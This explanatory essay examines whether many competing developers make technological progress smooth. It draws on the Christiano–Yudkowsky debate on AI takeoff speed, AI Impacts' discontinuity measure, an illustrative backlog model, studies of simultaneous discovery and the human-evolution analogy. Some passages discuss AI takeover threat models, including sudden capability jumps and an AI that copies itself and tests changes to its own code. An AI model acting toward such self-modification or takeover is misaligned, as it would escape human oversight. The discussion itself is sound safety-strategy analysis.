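# Does the number of competing developers predict smooth technological progress?

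## What the claim says and how a jump is measured

According to an influential claim, technological progress tends to be smooth in fields where many well-funded developers pursue the same goal, because one of them makes each improvement soon after it becomes possible. In a field with few people or little money, possible improvements can go unmade for years, and whoever finally makes them can jump far ahead of the earlier trend.

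A developer is any organisation or team that tries to improve a technology, such as a shipyard, a university group or an AI company. The frontier is the best performance any developer has reached. A jump is a single advance that would have taken years on the earlier trend.

### The dispute over AI takeoff

The claim is prominent because of an argument about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces the argument back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual change over decades and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected one that could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. The speed matters because a gradual takeoff would let people test weaker systems and win government support before the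 dangerous ones exist. A sudden takeoff would give little warning, so safety methods would have to be ready beforehand.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress would be gradual. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. His main argument was that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world. Competing developers would have a reason to build the worse version because it would be very profitable.

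Yudkowsky posted a running, mostly scornful commentary on the essay in September 2021, and he and Christiano argued in online chats through that autumn. In one chat, Christiano reduced his view to two premises. The first is that many people will generally pursue a goal that is worth a lot of money. The second is that where many people have been making slow, steady progress, giant jumps surprise him, and he does not expect most of the total progress to come from them. In a slightly different version a few weeks earlier, he said that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong regularity of technology, and that bigger returns draw in more people, which he considered a somewhat weaker regularity of sociology.

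He offered these as typical patterns and wrote, "Those aren't claims about what is always true." In late 2021 he put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own definition, and perhaps 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky has in mind. For problems in algorithm design that people care about, he guessed that about a tenth of progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. He also treated crowding as a matter of degree. In his account, the probability of a particular jump depends on how fast the metric was already improving, how many people had worked on it and how directly they had aimed at it, and how many people are behind the new attempt. That probability shrinks as the earlier efforts grow, but it never reaches zero.

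Christiano also addressed the worry that a wholly new method could cause a jump. He argued that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones and take work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention to a new method until it has overtaken the old one. In a big field, people notice it earlier and invest heavily in it well before it catches up, so an observer sees two continuous curves and can estimate when they will cross.

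Yudkowsky agreed that useful things often take a lot of work, but denied that this was enough to support the claim. He argued that 20 or 200 people can sometimes do the work, that core research groups often stop gaining from extra members beyond about 50, and that a decisive system need not have a predecessor that could already do much of the same job. He thought world-changing AI might come from a line of research that had received little effort since a prototype two years earlier. Investors back what already works, so research that becomes valuable only past some threshold can stay poorly funded until it gets there. His favourite precedent was the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans, which Christiano thought a bad guide because evolution was never selecting for science or technology. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay, takes a related view. Its author expects superintelligence to come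 from a paradigm quite unlike today's large language models, and estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree.

So the two men could agree that crowded fields progress smoothly and still disagree about AI. When Yudkowsky asked him, Christiano agreed that his forecast relies on the assumption that the decisive work will happen in the mainstream. He expected more work to go into anything close to world-changing AI than went into language models in 2021. He thought language models were not yet very competitive, and estimated that the field was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than semiconductors.

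The number of competing developers depends on how the field is defined. Few people were building heavier-than-air flying machines when the Wright brothers started, but a fair number were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Any breakthrough's field will look empty if it is defined narrowly enough, so a defender of the claim could excuse every jump after the fact. It is safest to define the field by the goal that people are paying for, before looking at the size of the jump. Broad fields also look smoother than their parts for a purely statistical reason, because a sudden gain in one part is averaged with quiet years in the others.

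The number of developers might predict smooth progress without causing it. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements will attract many developers, while one that offers a few large and very difficult improvements will attract few. If that fully explains the correlation, removing half of the developers would not make progress jumpier. This distinction matters for any industry that is losing developers.

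### Measuring a jump in years

None of this can be tested without some way to say how big a jump is. The research group AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, uses a simple one. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the size of a "discontinuity" (the group's word for a jump) is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds a correction for the time that went by in the meantime:

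jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last record

Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 20 units at once. That gain would have taken ten years at the old pace, so the metric has jumped ten years. If the gain came a full year after the previous record, the metric would have gained 2 of those units on the old trend, so the formula gives nine years. In a larger example from AI Impacts, a metric that has been rising by 2 a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. It has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

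Because the measure subtracts expected progress, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day has a jump of zero, since it has only returned to its trend. Such long pauses should occur especially in neglected fields, so the measure will sometimes show no jump there even when people at the time saw a sensational advance.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends and lists 88 substantial jumps, 20 of them robust. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, which on average accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.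 The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

The answer can change completely with the choice of metric. When the Eiffel Tower went up in 1889, it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures still standing at the time. Alexander gives an imaginary example closer to the takeoff dispute, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. There is no jump on a logarithmic scale of IQ, but there is an enormous one on any scale of social effect.

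The right metric for testing Christiano's claim is the one developers were trying to improve. A jump on a measure that nobody cared about does not count against the claim, because its premises are about people working toward a goal.

The size of a jump also depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 200 over fifty years, then reaches 400 a year later. If the old trend was a straight line, it rose 2 units a year, so the last year brought a hundred years of progress and the jump is 99 years. If the trend was exponential, it doubled every fifty years, so the last year brought fifty years of progress and the jump is 49 years. AI Impacts assumes one of these two shapes unless the data clearly fit another, and leans towards the exponential when in doubt. Real cases can be far more sensitive to the choice of trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* is about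 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Land speed records show no jump of ten years or more against a single straight line, but four jumps of between 12 and 25 years if the history is split into several straight lines.

The ten-year bar is too high to be very useful for AI. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in an image-recognition contest set off the current enthusiasm for deep learning, does not meet it, and the earlier trend in that contest covered only two years. A three-year jump would not meet it either, though three years could cover most of a takeoff. Reporting a jump's size in years, along with the metric and the assumed trend, is more informative than saying only whether a jump occurred.

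### What "many competitors" can mean

"Many competitors" can refer to four quantities that often change independently. The simplest is the number of developers, meaning separate organisations that each try to advance the frontier.

Total effort is the money, skilled labour and, in AI, computing power that all developers put in together. A hundred small teams can easily put in less than one rich company. Christiano's premises are mostly about effort, since he speaks of people and money. Elsewhere in the exchange, he argued that large coalitions with huge sums behind them systematically beat small ones, and an industry that works that way may well end up with few developers. If total effort keeps progress smooth, three companies that spend as much as twenty used to spend should keep it about as smooth.

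Independence is the degree to which developers pursue different ideas. Twenty laboratories that follow the same recipe explore hardly more ideas than one, and they will all miss the same improvement. The effective number of developers accounts for this by counting how many equal-sized, fully independent developers would be equivalent to the actual ones. For twenty close imitators, it may not be much above one.

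Copying is the spread of one developer's advance to the others through publications, products, staff who change jobs, or imitation. It lets every rival start the next round from the new frontier, which keeps the pioneer from pulling further and further ahead alone, but it cannot shrink the leap the pioneer has just made. Copying can also make developers less independent, because those who all copy the leader end up working on the leader's idea.

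The most useful cases are those in which these quantities vary separately. Human evolution is the extreme case, a single search process with no rival whose successes it could copy. The *Great Eastern*, the atomic bomb and the first aeroplane each came from very few developers, but their funding ranged from a bicycle shop's earnings for the aeroplane to a wartime state programme for the bomb. Go, protein folding and Atari video games were small research fields in which one rich entrant, DeepMind, could raise the total effort very quickly. In computer chips and disk drives, the number of makers fell to a few while the survivors kept spending heavily, which is as close as history allows to changing the number of developers alone. Frontier AI is the case Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about, and the number of developers may now be falling even as their budgets grow.

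## Why more developers should mean smaller jumps: a worked model

A simple model shows how the number of developers could affect the size of jumps, and which assumptions the effect depends on. The model does not come from a published source, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose new improvements become possible in a field at a steady rate of r per year, as materials, tools and background knowledge get better. N developers look for them. Each developer finds any given improvement at a rate of λ per year, independently of the others, so if λ is 0.2, a developer working alone would need five years on average. Once one developer finds an improvement, the others copy it immediately. A developer who has searched for three years without success is no more likely to succeed next year than one who has just started. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, note that economists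 built their models of patent races on this assumption around 1980.

Together, N developers find any given improvement at a rate of Nλ per year, which gives two formulas:

average wait in years = 1 ÷ (N × λ)

number of untaken improvements = r ÷ (N × λ)

The number of untaken improvements equals the yearly inflow times the average wait, just as a hotel that receives ten guests a day for five-night stays has fifty guests. With r = 10 and λ = 0.2, a lone developer leaves 50 improvements untaken, five developers leave 10, and ten leave 5.

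Suppose a newcomer arrives and makes all the untaken improvements at once. The field normally makes r improvements a year, so the newcomer's jump is 1 ÷ (Nλ) years of progress. That is five years if the field had one developer, one year if it had five, and half a year if it had ten. The rate r cancels out, so the jump is the same number of years however many improvements the field makes each year.

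A real newcomer would need time to find improvements. Suppose it finds any given improvement at a rate of 4 per year, twenty times the rate of an ordinary developer. In its first year alongside a lone incumbent, the field makes about 57 improvements instead of the usual 10, a jump of 4.7 years. Alongside ten incumbents, it raises the year's total only to about 13, a jump of a third of a year.

The benefit of adding developers falls quickly as their number grows. Going from one developer to two cuts the possible jump from five years to two and a half, while going from five to ten cuts it only from one year to half a year. In this model, an industry that shrinks from ten developers to five therefore becomes slightly more prone to large jumps, and one that shrinks from two to one becomes much more so.

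In the long run, this field makes r improvements a year whatever the number of developers, N, because somebody eventually makes each one. In the comments on the 2021 debate, one participant asked why more people would make progress more continuous and not simply faster. In the model, this happens because more developers leave a smaller backlog for anyone to collect at once.

The backlog exists only because the improvements do not depend on one another. If each one became possible only after someone had made the previous one, a lone developer would be slow, but no backlog would build up. A fast newcomer would then make the trend steeper without causing a jump. Most fields probably have both dependent and independent improvements.

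Some historical evidence fits a short average wait between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most could not have, and people tend to invent useful technologies quite soon after they become possible. Possible exceptions include the bicycle and the randomised clinical trial, though closer study sometimes turns up a missing precursor. But Potter could only examine inventions that somebody eventually made, so his sample leaves out the longest waits, those still going on.

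### Budgets, similar bets and copying

The model gives every developer the same λ. If a developer's λ is instead proportional to its budget, the total rate depends only on total spending, so two developers with 500 million dollars each leave the same backlog as ten with 100 million each. The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar point about talent in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he described a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists, who would between them eventually have made the same discoveries.

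It is a strong assumption that a developer's search rate is proportional to its budget. If the rate grows only with the square root of the budget, perhaps because everyone in a company follows one plan, then ten developers sharing a fixed sum search about 41% faster in total than five would. If big projects are disproportionately productive, as Christiano believes of large coalitions, concentrating the money makes the total search faster. The survivors in a shrinking industry may also change how much they spend, which economists have studied in work on market competition and innovation.

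Developers may also make similar bets. Statisticians face a comparable problem when they average measurements that share some of their errors, and they calculate how many fully independent measurements would be equally informative:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two measurements, from 0 for independent measurements to 1 for perfect copies. The formula applies to developers only by analogy, because it describes averages rather than searches, but it gives an idea of how much similarity between developers could matter. The table uses λ = 0.2 as before.

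| Developers | Jump with independent bets | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 | Jump at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 1 | 5 years |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 1.5 | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 1.7 | 3 years |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 1.8 | 2.8 years |
| 20 | 0.25 years | 1.9 | 2.6 years |

At ρ = 0.5, the effective number stays below two however many developers there are. Halving the number of developers from ten to five hardly changes the possible jump, which was already large. In such a field, losing one developer with unusual ideas could matter more than losing several that use the common approach.

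The same problem appears in the model if developers share a blind spot. Suppose that ten improvements become possible each year. Eight fit the recipe that all ten developers follow, and each developer finds those at the usual rate of 0.2. The other two require an unfashionable approach, and each developer finds those at a rate of only 0.01. On average, the eight take half a year to be found and the two take ten years, so the backlog is 24 improvements, compared with 5 without the blind spot. Two developers with no blind spot would do about as well, with a backlog of 25.

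The model also assumes instant copying. If nobody can copy, each developer must find every improvement itself and is missing 50 on average, no matter how many rivals it has. The best of ten such developers is missing about 42, but only 5 are missing from all ten. A newcomer who combined their private discoveries would jump 3.7 years ahead of the best of them without discovering anything.

There is a tradeoff between copying and independence, as scientific isolation during the First World War illustrates. *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review by Matt Clancy at New Things Under the Sun, reports that scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics drifted further apart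 each year until the war ended, so the two groups were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel.

The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe whole subfields that flourished around Andrei Kolmogorov and his students in Moscow but attracted far less work in the United States than the country's size would suggest. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Under the model, combining the two bodies of work should have produced a jump, and it did for some problems. But the total number of American papers and their citations changed little. New Things Under the Sun suggests two explanations: the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or both sides may have discovered them independently.

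### Lumpiness

In the model so far, all improvements are the same size. Lumpiness is the extent to which progress depends on a few big discoveries rather than many small ones. If a field normally makes ten improvements a year, a discovery worth a hundred of them delivers ten years of progress at once. Having more developers brings that discovery sooner but doesn't make the jump smaller.

How often this happens depends on how the sizes of discoveries are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which larger sizes quickly become rare, the largest of 100 discoveries makes up about 5% of the total on average, and the largest of 1,000 less than 1%. Progress in such a field becomes smoother as discoveries accumulate.

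Other distributions have much heavier tails. In a power law, the probability that a discovery is larger than x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^a, where a is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, discoveries at least a hundred times as large are only ten times as rare. The largest single discovery then accounts for about half of all progress or more, whether people have made a hundred discoveries or a million, so adding developers doesn't reduce that share. With an exponent of 1.5, the share does fall, but cutting it by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times as many discoveries.

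One participant in the 2021 comments proposed describing any field by two parameters, how lumpy its available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. For a given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. But even with tens of trillions of dollars invested in AI, the available discoveries could be lumpy enough to make progress abrupt. The participant considered this an open empirical question but leaned towards smoothness, because even a brilliant idea leaves many details to work out and the final result adds up many separate steps. Another participant was less confident that the steps would average out, because the effects of inventions have a heavy tail. For example, the atomic bomb might look like a modest jump in military technology as a whole and still have mattered enormously.

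Extra effort can also make a big discovery look smaller when it is measured in years of progress. If doubling the effort raises the rate from ten ordinary discoveries a year to twenty, a discovery worth a hundred ordinary ones equals five years of progress instead of ten. Its share of total progress is the same, and so is the change people experience on the day it arrives. For AI safety, that change may matter more than the discovery's share of total progress.

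### Robin Hanson's case against lumps

Hanson, whose 2008 dispute with Yudkowsky started the argument about takeoff, thinks that innovation is usually not very lumpy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he cited a large research literature finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. He accepted exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. Lumpiness matters to him because unusually lumpy progress would be the main reason to expect one AI project to leap far ahead of the rest.

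Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that discarded everything humans knew about Go, learned without human games, and played better than its predecessors. Hanson answered that one big advance in AI, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Researchers had found that citations per paper follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once they are divided by the discipline's average for that year. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more unevenly distributed, but he expected no such difference. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his broader view that, by this measure, academic progress is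 not lumpy in any field, though a few bigger advances occasionally appear.

The test has two weaknesses. Hanson himself pointed out that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, though he thought this unlikely. The curve would then look the same in every field, however lumpy the field was. The other weakness is that the common curve is a lognormal in which a small number of papers collect a large share of the citations. At best, the test could show that AI is no lumpier than other sciences, not that any of them are smooth.

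Readers of Overcoming Bias also suggested that an improvement that helps produce further improvements could grow from a small lump into the largest one ever. So far, there have been few such improvements, and their multiplying effects have been small. A reader also pointed out that the first atomic bomb required many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion alone, before the yield went from nothing to 22 kilotons. When a product works only once all its parts are in place, developers' many small steps can look like one giant step to everyone else.

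Where a rough version does have value, competition can break a big advance into smaller ones. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, offers evidence from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein used facts known beforehand to predict how many citations each structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams finished the more promising structures over two months sooner, but the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that had less need to publish first, which suggests that competition was part of the cause. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. So crowded areas got a rough version early and a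 better one afterwards, much as Christiano expects of powerful AI.

### Evidence from simultaneous discovery

Improvements that nobody has made are hard to count, but those that two people made at nearly the same time are easier. If several developers are each likely to find an improvement soon, two of them will often find it before either hears of the other's work. In the model with λ = 0.2, the probability that at least one rival independently finds the same improvement within a year is 55% with five developers and 83% with ten.

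Simultaneous discoveries are easy to find. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. The cases in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* include the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s.

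According to Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at about the same time. The few true one-off inventions often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Merton drew the radical conclusion that all discoveries are potentially multiple and that those with a single discoverer need explaining (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014).

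Merton still thought the number of researchers mattered. He argued that a discovery is inevitable only when enough competent people work on the problem, and that nobody knew how many were enough. Historians usually know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders gave only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, they might lower the chance of solving it at all. In the model, this means reducing N without knowing λ.

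The lists are biased because they include only discoveries that more than one person made. New Things Under the Sun reports several studies that start from a whole population of projects, and these find far fewer duplicates. In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of those who replied, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened with their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk per project was about 2.5%. Painter and colleagues looked at 3,488 new technical words that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. For 5.6% of these words, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, though some of those papers shared authors.

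The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%. Rivals who gave up before filing do not appear in these records.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides the most careful measurement, using the Protein Data Bank, an archive to which structural biologists must submit their results before publishing. The archive keeps each submission secret until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams had independently submitted results for the same or a very similar protein before any of the results came out. Each team would therefore have made the discovery without the others.

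Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Only 5.6% of the races had three or more competitors. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones. They also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the risk of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27%, while the actual risk was about 3%. Scientists' impressions of how crowded their field is may therefore be badly wrong.

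Taken literally, these figures put most science very far from the model's crowded field. If a rival has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing a given idea each year, as New Things Under the Sun assumes, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years, and the average wait is around 40 years. The wait is probably shorter in structural biology, because the 3% risk that Hill and Stein measured applies to only a few months. If the secret period averages four months, the yearly risk is about 9% and the average wait about 11 years. They also left out races that ended less than two weeks apart, which makes their count low.

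These averages cover all of science, including many results that few people want. Important targets attract far more competition. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the object of a race than those at the 10th percentile. In the same data, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. This supports Christiano's premise that valuable goals attract people, at least when their value is visible in advance. If an idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it goes unfound for 20 years drops to 12%.

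*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same unevenness across a much wider range of discoveries. If every discovery were equally easy to find and everyone searched independently, the number of people who made each one would follow a Poisson distribution, and very large groups of co-discoverers would be rare. Li and colleagues checked this against 264 historical cases collected by Merton, 1,434 from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified among research papers with the help of a language model. All four collections had a long tail instead, with many discoverers for a few discoveries and few for most.

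Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable once the intellectual conditions are right. But their fourth collection defines "the same discovery" broadly, grouping influential papers that all displaced the same earlier work. Counts like this need checking by hand. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identified 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of those were cases of the same authors spreading their findings over several papers, which left 34 independent ones.

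The long tail means that the model's single λ is wrong in an important way. Researchers crowd around some targets and neglect others, so a field can look busy while most of its possible improvements wait for a long time. That does little harm if the neglected ones are minor. New Things Under the Sun argues that the real weakness is in ideas whose importance isn't apparent beforehand, because few people try them and a long time may pass before anyone else does. Yudkowsky worries about a similar case, in which investors ignore a line of research until it crosses some threshold. If extra developers pursued the improvements that already looked important, they would leave these ideas almost untouched.

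## Human evolution: a search with no rivals to copy

Human intelligence is Yudkowsky's main example of a line of development that looked unpromising for a long time and then changed the world. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split a few million years ago. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee brain about 28 billion, and the two have much the same parts. Yet only humans have built farms, cities and nuclear power stations.

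AI Impacts calls the resulting argument "hominid variation". Humans are vastly more successful than their closest relatives in certain ways, although the two diverged recently in evolutionary terms. This suggests that somewhere near the human level, evolution produced a jump in the returns to intelligence, if not in intelligence itself. AI research might then produce a similar jump.

One version of the argument is that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and that AI developers can multiply the compute behind a model by that much fairly quickly. But neuron counts are a poor guide to ability, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, more than a human.

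Yudkowsky relies on a more abstract version of the argument. He reasons that natural selection cannot have added many genes in a few million years, so a modest change to a brain that had evolved only for the life of an ape must be able to open up a huge range of abilities, including many that no ancestor ever used. In the transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, he describes a space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". He argues that such designs exist whatever evolution was selecting for, so AI developers could come across one too.

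### When the jump happened

Whether evolution made a jump depends on the metric. Brain size roughly tripled over about three million years, with many intermediate species. Technology changed much more abruptly. People with modern brains lived for at least 100,000 years before the first farms appeared, about 10,000 years ago, so the genetic change was not enough by itself. If the human and chimpanzee lineages split six million years ago, everything from the first farm to the first spacecraft happened in the last 0.2% of the time since. One participant in the online debate put the turning point at agriculture, which let people live close together in large numbers.

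Vinding (*Chimps, Humans, and AI*, 2020) argues that the difference in technological competence between modern humans and chimpanzees is a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. AI Impacts likewise notes that any metric that begins at zero presumably has to leave it once. AI systems learn from what people already know, so they do not have to take that step again.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to retrace human history, but it does not cover abilities that humans lack. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could read its own code, copy itself and test changes on the copies, which no person can do with a brain.

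### Christiano's replies

Christiano's main reply, in the 2018 essay, is that natural selection did not reward apes for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities have little to do with the tasks apes face, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made apes much better at them. Selection can gradually improve the traits it selects for while other traits improve very abruptly. In industry, too, features that nobody is trying to improve change suddenly all the time. People who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so Christiano expects its usefulness to rise steadily.

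Another reply is that natural selection has no foresight. A trait spreads because it helps now, not because of what it might make possible for distant descendants. Human investors can fund something for years before it pays. Christiano also pointed out that selection acts on individuals. Intelligence is enormously valuable to a group whose members share what they know, but an individual gains very little from teaching the next generation.

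In a November 2021 chat, Yudkowsky tried to state Christiano's view. He suggested that if humans had been running the genomes, they would have copied every success, and early human brains would have developed among competitors "instead of being a lone artifact". Christiano did not see why he had to explain the human case away, but he accepted copying as part of his account. He also agreed that, in terms of how much the winner took, human evolution looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own.

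Christiano also argued there that large, well-funded coalitions beat small ones. Companies can form such coalitions, but species cannot. He offered this as a reason why no small group would end up with most of the power, which is a separate question from how large the jumps in progress would be. He also estimated that a year of progress in AI software is worth roughly a doubling of hardware, so even a brilliant small team would need a great deal of hardware to compete. Yudkowsky answered that small software teams often beat big corporations between 1980 and 2000, and he attributed the later dominance of big companies mostly to regulation.

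### Does this excuse the evidence?

In his published commentary with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had found a reason not to count human evolution, one of the few clear cases against his theory of smooth progress. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano reasoned that AI might go differently because evolution worked differently from human research, then went back to forecasting smooth progress as if it were the default. Yudkowsky granted that people who select for general ability should expect a somewhat different curve from evolution's, but he denied that this was a reason to expect the particular curve Christiano had in mind. He also wanted examples of partial success, such as a primate that can drive a car with ten times the human accident rate.

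Christiano's essay had put the point in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at the human case, that evolution had a 50% chance of producing such a jump even if intelligence behaves like any other technology, because selection was aimed elsewhere. Seeing the jump can then at most double the odds that intelligence is special. If the chance was 5%, seeing it could multiply those odds by up to 20. Yudkowsky replied that theories like this, which explain away the few contrary data points, often deserve a low prior probability. So the two men differ over the prior probability of the ordinary explanation, and a single event cannot settle that.

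### The cheetah argument

Christiano's points about copying and foresight imply that a smarter process than natural selection would have recognized early that human brains were promising. Yudkowsky designed his cheetah argument to show that such a process might not have.

He uses the letter G for whatever makes people generally capable. Brains can produce G, and G can produce other useful things, but it takes a lot of G to beat a specialist. As recently as a thousand years ago, humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth. If an investor had been in charge of cheetahs, able to copy any rival species and looking for predictable returns, he would have improved their muscles and tendons and envied falcons. He would have ignored humans because they ran slowly. By the time human intelligence could produce something faster than a cheetah, the competition between species was nearly over.

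In the AI version, faster cheetahs correspond to more profitable products, such as better factory robots, and early humans correspond to research on general AI that is still mediocre at everything customers want. Companies watch each other closely, but they all copy what already sells, so general AI gets little money until it is about to overtake everything. In the worked model, this is a blind spot that every developer shares.

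Christiano accepted most of this mapping, including the possibility that early general AI would make a poor robot, but he objected to using running as the test. He cared about when AI becomes useful to the people who design robots. Evolution has no counterpart to that, because early humans did not help cheetahs evolve faster. Mediocre general AI could help engineers long before it could outperform their products. He thought it would be spectacularly valuable for speeding up research, above all AI research, and that this would start years before anything could take over the world. To Yudkowsky, an AI that could replace human designers sounded like one that was about to end the world or had already done so.

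They also disagreed about biology. Christiano thought that good brains are useful early, even without tools. He expected an elephant with a human brain to beat ordinary elephants once the brain had adapted to its body. Yudkowsky found this strange, since an unarmed person does badly against a chimpanzee or an elephant. Christiano admitted that he knew little about how animals control their movements and could change his mind. If Christiano is right about brains, a foresighted investor would have noticed the human lineage much sooner.

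People have invested heavily in faster runners. The essayist Gwern pointed out in the comments that breeders worked on horses for thousands of years, and that quarter horses now reach about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's top speed. Anyone who invested in the horse economy a century ago would still have done badly, because cars and aircraft took over. Christiano replied that cars had replaced horses slowly, after many bad cars. Another commenter answered that those bad cars had attracted little attention, so horse investors could still have been surprised.

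The argument works best if a partly developed general intelligence has no customers. General-purpose language models have since attracted enormous investment while still falling short of people at many tasks, which favours Christiano's view. Yudkowsky can still argue that the decisive line of research will be a different one, which nobody is funding yet.

### Rivals tens of millions of years behind

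When Yudkowsky described humanity as a corporation that had won the whole race with zero competitors, Christiano replied that it had competitors, but they were "tens of millions of years behind". He called that a reasonable timescale for the old game and a long one for the new game.

How much a lead matters depends on how fast the competitors can improve. When species could improve only through genetic change, a lead of a few million years was modest, since brains took about that long to triple in size. Once people could build on each other's knowledge, they made changes in centuries that would have taken genes far longer. The same lead then became unbeatable because no other species could respond in time.

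A lead of a few months between two AI companies could likewise become more important if AI research speeds up. Christiano expects this to happen gradually. In his published exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that a new, faster process overtakes an old one when the two are equally fast, so people should see the crossing coming. His example was cultural evolution overtaking biological evolution. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in human prehistory the two had been equally fast, and doubted that anyone could measure this, even for AI research today.

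### Was evolution really alone?

Evolution consists of many searches running in parallel. Millions of species evolve at the same time, and several human species, including the Neanderthals, were alive together until roughly 40,000 years ago. Within each species, many individuals carry different mutations, and sexual reproduction combines the useful ones. People who use human evolution to support a rule about competition often treat it as a single search process, which is wrong if the rule is about the number of developers.

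Evolution involves little copying between species. Microbes swap genes and close relatives sometimes interbreed, but an ape cannot acquire a falcon's wings. Evolution therefore resembles the version of the worked model in which developers cannot copy each other, so extra rivals do not shrink a developer's own backlog.

Species also lack a shared goal, because natural selection favors only traits that help them survive and reproduce in a particular environment. No species was competing to invent technology. Evolution therefore had millions of developers if we count species competing to reproduce, but none if we count species competing to develop technology. It seems to have had a single developer only in hindsight, because we focus on the species that won.

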